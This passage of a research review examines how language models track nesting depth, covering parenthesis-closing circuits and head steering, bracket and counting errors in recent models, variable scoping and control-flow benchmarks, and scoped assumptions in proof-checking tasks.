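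The prompts do not show whether the models count, or what they count if they do. The prompts contain no closing brackets, so the number of opening brackets equals the depth, and each extra level also makes the line longer. The order of the brackets would matter in `print(sum([4, 2`, which needs `]))`, but it doesn't matter in these prompts because they use only round brackets.

### Many votes, few of them reliable

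In its last step, a transformer turns one list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. That list is the sum of contributions from all the attention heads and feed-forward neurons, so each component in effect adds its own amount to every token's score. Rai and colleagues computed these amounts separately and checked whether each component scored the correct parenthesis token at least as high as the other three.

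In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 attention heads reached 70% accuracy at exactly one depth, six at two depths, and one at all four. Of the neurons, 852 did so at one depth and six at two. Rai and colleagues call a component's mechanism sound if the component reaches 70% at more than one depth. A component can succeed at a single depth without counting, because one that promotes `)` for every prompt is always right at depth one and never right at the others.

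Only one head, in layer 30, worked at all four depths. It was right almost 100% of the time, while the whole model averaged 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open, which in these prompts is `print`. The activations at `print` cannot supply the depth, because they depend only on the text up to that point, which is the same at every depth apart from the number. The depth must therefore come from the other tokens the head attends to, or from how it divides its attention between them and `print`. Rai and colleagues studied only components that affect the output directly, so they did not trace where the model first computes the depth.

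Neurons are more limited than heads. Each neuron adds a fixed list of scores, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. One neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama has `)` near the bottom of its list and both `)))` and `))))` near the top. At depth one its multiplier averages −1.04, which reverses the order of the list and favours `)`. At depth four the multiplier averages 1.29, which raises `))))` but also `)))`. A neuron of this kind can rank the right token first at no more than two depths.

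Rai and colleagues use the term "noisy promotion" for cases like this, where a component promotes wrong tokens along with the right one. It was also common among attention heads, and they found no component that reliably promoted a token only when it was correct.

The model makes an error when the noise adds up to more than the reliable votes. The made-up scores below illustrate this for a prompt of depth four.

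| Source of the votes | Score for `)))` | Score for `))))` | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | 1 | 2 | `))))` |
| All other components | 3 | 1.5 | `)))` |
| Total | 4 | 3.5 | `)))` |
| Total with the reliable head doubled | 5 | 5.5 | `))))` |

### Strengthening the reliable heads

The last row of the table describes the idea behind RASTEER, which Rai and colleagues used to test their account. RASTEER ranks components first by the number of depths at which they are accurate, then by how closely their support for each token matches the right answers. It then multiplies the output of the top components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. It uses the same components and the same factor at every depth and position in the text, because in practice nobody knows in advance how many parentheses a line will need.

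Strengthening five attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% at depth three, and strengthening ten did the same at depth four. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% at every depth, except GPT-2 Small at depth four. Strengthening neurons instead had little effect, particularly in the smaller models.

Rai and colleagues also checked general coding ability on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Strengthening 20 heads changed CodeLlama's score from 30.48% to 29.87% and Pythia's from 10.36% to 10.97%, a difference of one problem each. Llama2's score rose from 11.58% to 17.07%, or nine problems. HumanEval tests whole programs, so this gain may have little to do with parentheses. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by between 1 and 1.5 percentage points.

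These results show that models that always failed at a given depth already had components that could produce the right answer there. They are weaker evidence that those components track depth. Llama2 failed only at depth four, so adding a fixed bonus to the score of `))))` might have helped it just as much. Comparing the two methods would show whether the heads contribute anything beyond a push towards longer tokens. Rai and colleagues warn that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well the method works.

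The experiments nevertheless make it doubtful that a whole model must use either a counter or a stack. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each raised accuracy at depth four to about 100%, so the model can reach the answer in more than one way. Other components may use cruder rules, like the circuit that averages opening brackets in Python lists. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that a model has no working counter. With mixed brackets, some heads might look up the type of the latest opener while others help determine the number of closers, though nobody has tested this in these models.

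### Bracket errors in newer models

The seven models date from 2019 to 2023, and newer models seldom get brackets wrong in common programming languages. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, collected 53,888 answers to 421 short Python problems from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the size of CodeLlama-7b. Only 0.40% of the answers either lacked code or contained code that Python's parser rejected for any reason, so at most one in 250 had a bracket error.

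Two versions of the same model that had further training did far worse. The parser rejected 63% of one version's answers and 67% of the other's. In the second version, 98.6% of the rejected answers had a closing bracket with no opening bracket, or with one of the wrong type. For example, `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):` has an extra closing parenthesis. Both versions had failed on only 0.42% of answers in an earlier run, so the later run may have loaded or served them incorrectly, but Fetanat could not establish the cause.

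A larger Qwen model that graded the code by reading it accepted 61% of the second version's rejected answers. Models can evidently miss bad syntax when reading code, even if they rarely write it.

For larger and more recent models too, most published figures cover syntax errors of every kind, so they give only an upper limit on bracket errors. *CodeEval* (2026) found syntax errors in 1.8% of Python answers on average, with some models near zero and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 7.3%. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reported rates of 27% for GPT-4 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a category that includes both syntax and type errors.

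Larger software tasks leave more room for mistakes. *RoadmapBench* (2026) classified the failures of coding agents that had to upgrade existing software. Code that would not build accounted for 5 of 136 failures by Claude Opus 4.7, 55 of 214 by GPT-5.4 and 116 of 303 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. This category includes missing names and mismatched types, which are probably more common than bracket errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analysed 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, and lists undeclared variables, missing imports and type mismatches among the frequent simple mistakes. It gives no rate for bracket errors because missing brackets were removed as a separate category for being narrower than the others.

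Models are less reliable in unfamiliar languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on deliberately odd programming languages and found compile errors in 15–20% of attempts in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and in 70–100% of attempts in the rarest languages. In standard Brainfuck, the only possible syntax error is an unmatched square bracket. If the benchmark follows that standard, most of the Brainfuck compile errors must be bracket errors.

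Clojure, whose programs consist largely of nested parentheses, is a more practical case, but the evidence is anecdotal. In April, a user in the Clojurians Log (2026), a chat archive, reported that models sometimes mix up parentheses and spend time and tokens trying to match them. In the forum thread *#_ as a semantic block-closing marker for LLM-friendly Clojure*, another user found that Claude Opus 4.6 almost never had trouble with them and fixed its own mistakes. The documentation for ClojureMCP's *clojure mcp*, a set of tools for coding agents, still recommends an add-on that repairs brackets automatically. Grammar-constrained generation can also prevent such errors by blocking tokens that would break the syntax.

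### How far current models can count

Ordinary code needs only small counts. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) introduced a test called Stable Counting Capacity, which measures how high models can count before they fail. The two Stanford researchers later revised the test in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) and extended it from 126 model variants to 205 models. In the new version, a model is given a row such as `a, a, a, a` and must say how many times the letter occurs, without using tools. Only the exact number is correct.

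Dai and Fan test counting by starting with one letter and adding one at a time. A model's counting capacity is the length at which it no longer gives the exact count more than half the time. Among models whose limit the test could determine, the median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
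| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. Results for the same model can differ by 20–30% between tests, so small gaps in the table mean little, but the drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is much larger. Newer models are not reliably better at this task. The median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for those from 2026, while the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million.

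Accuracy typically falls abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% over a range about one tenth the size of the capacity. The leaking counters in small LSTMs drifted gradually from the true value, but many errors here are round numbers or miss the true count by a round amount. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers. It made the same error when it had to write the number in words, so the error does not come from writing out the digits.

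The choice of symbol also affects how far a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. A counter that registered items regardless of their form would count equally far with either separator.

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made no difference to the median capacity, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. This is probably because identical letters give the model no way to mark its place. If it writes "40 so far", nothing in the row shows which letter was the fortieth. Reasoning helps much more when items differ. Claude Sonnet 5 could follow a chain of about 300 links of the form "this word points to that word", more than three times its capacity for letters. Brackets in code usually have distinct names and values around them, so they are more like the links than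 the letters.

Dai and Fan also looked for the count inside six open-weight models. Below the limit, probes of early layers recovered the exact count 69–96% of the time. Above it, the counts read from early layers still rose with the true count, but more slowly, while those read from the last layer fell. As in the parenthesis models, useful information seems to be present inside the model without reaching the output.

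An intervention by Dai and Fan suggests that some models carry a running count forward. They replaced the activations at the last eight to twelve letters of a row with those from a row of a different length, then let the row continue. In gpt-oss-20b, the answer continued exactly from the other row's count in 10 of 13 cases, and in two other models it did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. A transformer that counted only at the end, by averaging over all the letters, would have given the original count, because the text had not changed.

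It is less clear how much this ability matters elsewhere. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlates with the length of software task a model can complete, as measured by the research organization METR. The correlation is still 0.74 after adjusting for general ability. But Dai and Fan found it by screening 66 benchmarks, and they do not claim that long tasks require counting.

The test also does not measure nesting depth, because the count only goes up. The first version of the study included a task with nested brackets, in which a model had to count the records whose key matched the most deeply nested item. The best model managed 416 matches. That limit applies to the number of records, each of which can be checked separately, so it does not show how many levels of brackets the model can follow.

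Fetanat's study and this one both include Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The model loses count after 12 letters, yet at most one in 250 of its Python answers has a bracket error. These results are compatible because short functions rarely have 12 brackets open at once, and the model never has to state a total to close them.

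## Nested scopes and control flow in code

A model can close every bracket in a program correctly and still mispredict what the program does. Brackets, or indentation in Python, only mark where each function, loop or branch begins and ends. To predict the program's behavior, a model also has to track details that differ between these blocks, such as which value a name refers to or which loop a `break` exits.

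### Which x the program means

In this Python example, three functions sit side by side inside `outer`, and two of them assign their own value to `x`.

```python
def outer():
    x = 1
    def first():
        x = 2
        return x
    def second():
        x = 3
        return x
    def third():
        return x
    return first(), second(), third(), x
```

Calling `outer()` returns 2, 3, 1 and 1. Assigning to `x` inside a function creates a new local `x` that hides, or shadows, the outer one. `third` has no `x` of its own, so it uses the one in `outer`.

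| Where the program reads `x` | Depth (functions around it) | Latest earlier assignment at that depth | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `first` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `second` | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| `third` | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| last line of `outer` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the reads happen at depth two, and each refers to a different `x`. A counter would hold the same number in all three cases, so depth alone cannot determine which `x` to read.

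The lookup that finds the right bracket by its depth also fails for assignments. In `third`, the latest assignment at depth two is `x = 3`, which belongs to a function that has already ended. A correct search has to start from the line that opened the current function. It finds the latest `def` at the current depth, which is `third` itself, and looks for an assignment to `x` in that function. When it finds none, it moves out one level and searches `outer`, skipping the bodies of the other inner functions. Each of these lookups depends on the one before. The small transformers trained by Altabaa and colleagues managed two lookups in a row only on very short inputs.

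A stack would hold a table of names and values for each open function. In `third`, the top table has no `x`, so the model has to read the table below it. Matching brackets requires reading only the top of the stack.

Python also separates the nesting of the text from the nesting of calls. If `first` called `third`, `third` would still return 1, even though `x` is 2 in `first`. To predict what a program does, a model therefore needs the nesting of the text to resolve names and the chain of calls to determine where each function returns. Indentation doesn't match either of these, because `if` and `for` add a level without creating a scope.

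### Evidence on names and boundaries

In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) studied how transformers learn to link a variable to its definition. They trained a small model on programs containing only assignments and arithmetic. Early in training, its attention went mostly to symbols such as `=` and `;`. Later it shifted to the variables in the calculation, and accuracy rose sharply at the same time.

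Zhao and Du attribute the delay to how attention learns. The training signal for attending to the right token is proportional to the attention that token already gets. If a punctuation mark scores 7 points higher, the right token gets about 0.1% of the attention, so its training signal is weak. An extra training objective based on the links between variables improved performance on variable tasks more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. However, the small model's programs had no functions, so the model could find a variable by name without working out its scope.

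Names can also cause errors that look like scope errors. In *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (2025), agents writing physics simulations repeatedly used the variable `omega` before defining it or gave it the wrong type of value. Telling them that the variable had to be provided did not help, but renaming it `freq_val` did. The researchers suspected that the agents had mistaken a local variable for a global one, because `omega` appears so often in the software library they were using. Another possibility they considered was that the training data might have contained few uses of that name. Renaming would help in either case, so it does not show which explanation is right. Renaming the variable would not affect a memory of nesting depth.

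Models also sometimes go beyond the part of a program that a question covers. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) describes a model that was asked which assigned values were later used in one function of the mathematics library SymPy. The correct answer had 44 pairs of assignments and uses, but the model listed 260 because it included functions that the target function called. In another case, a model listed about 200 functions as having run, but the correct number was over 300. The researchers think models infer which code to include from its layout instead of following what runs.

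### Shortcuts for recursion in small models

A recursive function calls itself on smaller parts of a problem, so in principle it needs a record of the calls still in progress. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to reproduce the results of such functions and then worked out what the models had learned.

One recursive function adds 1 to a binary number. Starting from the right, it changes each 1 to 0 until it reaches a 0, which it changes to 1, so 1011 becomes 1100. The function calls itself once for each 1 at the end of the number, so the recursion depth depends on how many of these 1s there are.

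A model that wrote numbers from left to right used a method based on position. It found where the final run of 1s began, copied everything up to the digit before that run, replaced that digit with a 1 and filled the rest with 0s. When Zhang and colleagues changed the position information for the digit before the run, the model immediately started writing the ending. Changing the digits it had already written had much less effect.

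This method fails when the number consists only of 1s, because there is no earlier 0 to change. The number 111 should become 1000, but the model tends to stop one digit early and write 100. Zhang and colleagues found that the model failed on every such number, and that in 91% of all its failures the answer had exactly one 0 too few. A later paper, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), reports the same result. The failures occurred at the greatest recursion depth for each length, but a position shortcut caused them, not a faulty depth counter.

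Zhang and colleagues also tested two ways of listing the items in a tree. A tree with `a` at the top, `c` on its left and `t` on its right can be written in simplified form as `a (c) (t)`. A preorder traversal lists `a`, `c`, `t`, which is the order in the text, so a model can ignore the brackets. An inorder traversal lists `c`, `a`, `t`, so the model must hold back `a` until the left branch ends. The models handled preorder traversals of new trees but failed completely on inorder ones. They did better when doing only one to three steps of a traversal at a time, and some of their most important attention heads then followed the brackets. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to track depth.

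They left large pretrained models to later research. Rai and colleagues did partly comparable work on how larger models close parentheses, but they did not reconstruct a complete algorithm for recursion or use one to predict which programs a model would get wrong. The three benchmark studies below also do neither, and they evaluate larger models mainly by their answers.

### Deep nesting in an unfamiliar language

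Familiar keywords might let a model write nested code without fully tracking its structure. To remove this help, *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) introduced small languages for steering a robot around a grid. Each prompt contained the complete grammar, with random strings such as `v_takv` replacing words such as `loop`.

In the hardest task, ten models had to translate English instructions into code with blocks nested up to ten deep. Each model got 200 tasks and could reason step by step before answering. The table gives the percentage of programs that followed the grammar, left the robot in the right final state, and had exactly the required structure.

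| Model | Valid grammar | Right final state | Right structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Mimo-V2-flash | 21.5 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The other three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-nano, never produced the right structure.

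Given only a target state and free to choose their own program, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini wrote valid code every time, so the unfamiliar grammar was not the main obstacle for the best models. They reached the target in 96.5% and 90% of cases respectively, though a short program with little nesting can be enough to reach it.

The structure score also penalizes some changes unrelated to losing track of nesting. Models sometimes did a sum in advance, for example writing 7 where the instructions had 3 plus 4, which may explain GPT-5-mini's low score. But checking only the final state can miss mistakes, because an error in a branch that never runs does not affect that state.

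Li and colleagues varied the depth limit for one model, Mimo-V2-flash. It got the structure right in 39% of programs with a limit of two, 9% with ten and 0.5% with 20. Raising the nesting depth of arithmetic and logical expressions from one to three had a smaller effect, lowering the share with the right structure from 10.5% to 4%.

Length is a serious confound here because a higher depth limit lets the program generator put more blocks inside other blocks, which makes both the instructions and the required code longer. In the published example, the English instructions also contain square brackets that mirror the nesting of the code. A model could translate these instructions from left to right without working out the depth, as long as it kept its place in the text. Li and colleagues observed that models sometimes lost their place and repeated whole blocks.

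The grammar has one feature that a counter can't handle. All blocks end with the same bracket, but an `else` may follow only the first branch of an `if`, so the model must track what kind of block it is closing. When every `if` had an `else`, only 13% of Mimo-V2-flash's programs were valid, compared with 21.5% when about half did. A model that counted blocks without tracking their kinds would show this drop, but the extra length could explain it just as well, since each `else` adds another block.

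Familiar keywords made less difference than Li and colleagues suggest. When ordinary words replaced the random strings, 24.5% of the programs were valid. If this test also used 200 tasks, that is 49 valid programs, compared with 43 for the random strings, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### Following stated rules against habit

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out the result of a program rather than write one. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small version of the C language with assignments, conditions and loops. The main task is to predict the final values of a program's variables, with or without formal rules that define what each symbol does. The 11 models ranged from Qwen2.5 14B to GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

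Thimmaiah and colleagues tested models on 162 programs that they had adapted by hand from coding exercises and given random variable names. In one experiment, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In another, they replaced the usual symbols and keywords with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models will rarely have seen. Neither change affects how the program's blocks nest.

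GPT-5-mini got 100% of these programs right with the standard rules, 79% with swapped meanings and 99% with the new characters. QwQ 32B fell from 98% to 7% with swapped meanings but reached 86% with the new characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 98% or higher throughout. For most of the models, overriding a familiar meaning was thus much harder than learning a new symbol.

This problem also occurs without nesting. In another task, the models only had to list the rules that applied to a single statement, and a stop instruction replaced the body of any loop. Swapping the meanings still lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 93% to 65% in one of the two formats Thimmaiah and colleagues used for the rules.

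They also compared the hand-adapted programs with two harder sets, one translated by a language model from programming contest solutions and the other produced by a random program generator. The table gives each set's median properties and the models' accuracy, in percent, with no rules in the prompt.

| | Hand-adapted | Translated | Randomly generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 19 | 106 | 794 |
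| Deepest loop nesting in the text | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Deepest loop nesting that ran | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deepest `if` nesting in the text | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Deepest `if` nesting that ran | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Steps when the program runs | 20 | 180 | 190 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 94 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 82 | 16 |

The randomly generated programs take only slightly more steps than the translated ones, so the number of steps cannot explain the large drop in accuracy. But they are also more than seven times as long and nest far more deeply, and the comparison doesn't show how much each of these differences contributes to the drop. Most of the deeply nested code also never runs, so to get the right answer, a model has to skip long stretches and find where execution continues.

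Scoring also makes the drop look larger, because one wrong variable makes the whole answer wrong. On the randomly generated programs, GPT-5-mini predicted 91% of the variables correctly on average, but got every variable right in only 57% of programs.

One format of the rules describes an explicit stack of the loops in progress, with the innermost loop on top. On the randomly generated programs, GPT-5-mini scored 55% with these rules and 57% without any, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with them and 73% without. If the models had struggled only because they lacked the idea of a stack, the rules should have raised these scores. A model may still be unable to maintain a stack reliably after being told about one. Only four of the 11 models could write out any complete execution trace correctly, and none got more than 35% right.

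Thimmaiah and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of nesting separately from length, data flow and number of steps. On the hand-adapted programs, the depth of the loops that ran was the strongest predictor of errors for most of the models included. For GPT-4o-mini without rules, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of loop depth lowered the odds of a correct answer by 30%. The same change lowered the odds by 13% for lines of code and by 1% for number of steps.

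This is some evidence that nesting has its own effect, but the measures are closely correlated, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. The analysis also left out models that got at least 90% right, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these programs. On the randomly generated programs, the number of assignments was usually a stronger predictor than loop depth.

The loops in the hand-adapted programs are also too shallow to test a depth counter. Half of the programs ran loops no more than one deep, and even GPT-2 Small closed two levels of parentheses without errors. A nested loop is harder for reasons other than depth, since the model has to restart the inner loop each time and keep track of its place in the outer one.

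### Nested branches and loops in real programs

Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, studied how models reason about ordinary Python code. They took functions from popular software projects and earlier benchmarks, together with the other functions these call, then ran the code and recorded what happened. From 1,200 problems they chose 500, half of lower and half of higher complexity. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5-mini and Meta's CWM, each in a version with more reasoning and one with less or none.

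When the models had to predict a function's output, their average accuracy fell from 72% on the simpler problems to 36% on the complex ones. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, fell from 78% to 44%. Predicting an input that would produce a given output was harder, with averages of 66% and 28%. Liu and colleagues also asked which branches a program would take, using 100 problems from each group. The share of problems with every branch predicted correctly fell from 72% to 23%.

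Complex programs contain more branches, so this last score would fall even if models predicted each branch just as accurately. But the average share of branches that models predicted correctly also fell, from 76% to 49%. Each branch is a yes-or-no question, so 49% is about what guessing would give. One version of CWM scored only 23%, well below that level, so some answers may have been missing or badly formatted.

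Models had the most trouble with nested `if` statements and nested loops. *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning* (2025) had found the same pattern on four older benchmarks. Both studies group programs by the constructs they contain, and programs with nested loops tend to be harder in other ways too.

The complexity groups mix these difficulties even more. Liu and colleagues placed a program in a group only if it was at the high or low end on at least six of nine measures. Only one of these is nesting depth, and the others include the number of variables, dependencies between classes and calls to outside software. For Gemini 3 Pro's input predictions, success had a correlation of −0.57 with nesting and a stronger one, −0.62, with calls to outside software. Longer chains of function calls also went with more failures, which could reflect trouble tracking where each call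 returns or just the extra code to read.

Liu and colleagues read the models' reasoning in 400 failures and sorted the causes into 18 categories. One is mistakes in tracking the call stack, but others have little to do with nesting. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro treated "not a number", a special value for undefined results, as a finite number and so predicted the wrong branch. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly determined how many times a loop would run but started with the wrong value for one of its variables.

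Code complexity seems to be a poorer guide to failure when models write code than when they predict what it does. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) compared failures across several code-writing benchmarks and found that code complexity could not consistently explain them. A model writing a program can often use a simpler structure, which is not an option when it predicts the output of an existing program.

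### Depth, its confounds and counting

None of these comparisons changes depth while keeping everything else the same.

| Comparison | Nesting depth | Program length | Steps | Syntax | Variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: depth limits | 2 to 20 | grows | grows | equally unfamiliar | none |
| Thimmaiah and colleagues: swapped meanings | same | same | can change | familiar symbols, new meanings | same |
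| Thimmaiah and colleagues: new characters | same | same, but more tokens | same | unfamiliar | same |
| Thimmaiah and colleagues: translated and random programs | 1 to 6 for loops | 106 to 794 lines | 180 to 190 | same | differ |
| Liu and colleagues: complexity groups | not isolated | not fixed | not fixed | Python | differ |

For Li and colleagues, each step is a part of the program the model has to write, since it does not have to run the code. The most recent models in these studies are about a year old, so current models may score higher.

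A cleaner test of depth would use the same statements, names and number of steps in every program and change only the nesting. For example, it could compare ten conditions placed one inside another with the same ten conditions placed one after another. With every condition true, both programs would run the same statements.

Even if models clearly made more errors at greater nesting depth, that would not show that counting causes the errors. A model with a true stack could run out of room, a lookup could pick the wrong earlier line, or a model could lose its place in its own reasoning. The existing evidence on code does not identify counting as the cause, because the studies of large models do not change an internal depth signal and their scores do not separate the mistakes a counter would make from other mistakes.

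These studies also reveal little about shadowing. The robot language has no variables, and the small version of C keeps one table of values for the whole program. The Python functions that Liu and colleagues used can contain shadowed names, but none of the nine complexity measures accounts for shadowing.

The example with `x` could be a more direct test, because different mistakes would give different answers. Suppose `first` returns `third()` instead of `x`, and `second` contains another function, placed after `x = 3`, that sets `x` to 4. Calling `first()` should still give 1. A model that used the `x` of the calling function would answer 2, one that chose the latest assignment at the same depth would answer 3, and one that chose the latest assignment of all would answer 4. An answer of 3 would suggest that the model used depth without keeping track of which function was still open. Researchers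 could look for that depth signal inside the model and change it.

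## Nested assumptions in proofs

In a mathematical proof, one can open a temporary assumption, reason from it and close it again, much as a program enters and leaves a function. To prove "if B then C", for example, one assumes B, derives C and then closes the assumption. The rest of the proof can use the statement "if B then C", but not B or C on its own. Logicians call this method conditional proof, and the part of the proof where the assumption holds a subproof.

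### Two subproofs at the same depth

The proof below is about any whole number n. It contains two subproofs and one mistake.

| Line | Statement | Open assumption | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assume n is divisible by 4 | divisible by 4 | 1 |
| 2 | n is even | divisible by 4 | 1 |
| 3 | If n is divisible by 4, then n is even | none | 0 |
| 4 | Assume n is divisible by 3 | divisible by 3 | 1 |
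| 5 | n is divisible by 12 (from lines 1 and 4) | divisible by 3 | 1 |
| 6 | If n is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 12 | none | 0 |

Line 6 is false, since 9 is divisible by 3 but not by 12. The mistake is in line 5, which uses the assumption in line 1 after it closed at line 3. A depth count cannot detect this because it is 1 in both subproofs, which shows that one assumption is open but not which one. If the second subproof had been nested inside the first, both assumptions would have been open and line 5 would have been correct.

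*Towards applied theories based on computability logic* (2008) states the rule that a proof cannot refer to steps inside a subproof that has closed. The automated prover in *Generative Logic* (2025) enforces this rule. An inner subproof can use everything in the subproofs around it. When the inner subproof reaches its goal, the prover passes the result outward without the assumption and deletes everything else in the subproof. This is close to popping a stack when a pair of brackets closes, except that the subproof leaves a new statement one level down the stack.

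Depth can still help if a model has access to its earlier values. A line stays usable as long as the depth has not since fallen below that line's level. Line 2 is at level 1 and the depth falls to 0 at line 3, so line 2 is unusable from then on. A counter cannot apply this test because it keeps only the current depth. A transformer could in principle apply it using the earlier text.

### A proof language with visible scopes

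In ordinary English, it is often unclear where an assumption ends. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give the example of a text that supposes p, draws some conclusions and then turns to q. The reader has to guess, perhaps from a paragraph break, whether p is still assumed. The scope of a variable can also be unclear. *ProofGap* (2026) has a language model write out the missing scopes, then uses a fixed program to check that the model changed nothing else in the proof.

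Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoided the ambiguity with NDL, a proof language small enough to describe in a prompt. Every subproof has the form `assume B { ... }`, and the braces show exactly where the assumption holds. The formulas contain only letters and logical connectives, so a model cannot fall back on facts learned in training.

Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks, and they tested 24 models. In the basic writing task, models had to prove 400 statements, most of which can be proved in under 40 lines. In the checking task, models judged 300 proofs, half of them faulty, and had to locate and describe the first error. In the masking task, models restored formulas, rule names and assumptions that the researchers had hidden in 300 correct proofs. To restore a hidden assumption, a model has to work out which assumption a subproof must have started from for the rest of the proof to work. In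 other tasks, models fill in missing steps. The table gives scores in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Writing, strict | Writing, lenient | Checking | Masking | Checking long proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 94 | 98 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 92 | 89 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 92 | 90 | 64 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 92 | 86 | 79 | – |
| o3 | 53 | 80 | 82 | 75 | – |
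| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26 | 49 | 45 | 25 | – |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 23 | 5 | – |

The lenient score comes from a checker that repairs small slips and then continues checking the proof. Its repairs include adding missing braces, so the score does not count some errors in marking scope. Most of the slips in the published examples are of other kinds, such as taking the left half of an "and" statement when the proof needed the right half.

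The relevant category among the remaining errors is the use of a statement that does not hold at that point in the proof. It includes both statements from closed subproofs and statements that the proof never established. Arkoudas and Batzoglou do not separate the two, so their study gives no rate for out-of-scope errors.

In one failed proof, GPT-5 tried to derive A from "not C, or A" by treating the two cases in sibling subproofs. It wrote `assume (~C) { claim on A }` and `assume A { claim on A }`, where `claim` restates something that already holds. The claim is valid only in the second subproof, where A is assumed, although both subproofs have the same depth. A model that tracked only depth, and not which assumptions were open, could make this mistake. But GPT-5 had already taken for granted in its English plan that A would follow from the "or" statement, so a bad plan explains the error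 at least as well.

Another kind of error keeps the nesting depth correct but leaves an assumption without content. Models sometimes write `assume B_hyp { ... }`, where `B_hyp` is a label that stands for no formula, so the braces balance but the subproof assumes nothing. When checking proofs, GPT-5 rejected one proof for this error and missed the same error in another. Such inconsistency was common in all the models, so a single mistake is weak evidence of the method a model uses.

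### Hundreds of subproofs in one proof

The last column of the table comes from a much harder checking task with 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines. The proofs average 215.5 subproofs each, and a typical subproof is about five levels deep. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put one error into each of nine proofs and left the other 41 correct. They tested only the four strongest models, and the fourth, GPT-5.4, scored 44%.

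When only the verdict counted, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 69%, but accepting every proof would have scored 82%. Missing all nine faulty proofs would lower a score by only 18 points, so Claude Opus 4.5 must have rejected at least six correct proofs, and GPT-5.4, which scored 48%, must have rejected at least 17. The models' main problem was therefore rejecting correct proofs for errors they did not contain.

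These false alarms could come from losing track of which assumptions are open, since a valid step can look wrong when an assumption it depends on is missing. Length alone could also produce them. A model that wrongly flags one line in a thousand would reject about 3% of correct proofs with 31 lines, the average in the easier task, but 57% of those with 839 lines, the average here. The two tasks differ in both length and nesting, so comparing them can't separate the two effects, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou leave the effect of nesting depth on errors for later work.

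To test scope in particular, one could take a correct proof and change one citation to point to a closed sibling subproof at the same depth. A second copy of the proof would have an ordinary logical error on the same line for comparison. A model that relied on depth should miss the citation error more often than the logical error.

### Long chains without nested assumptions

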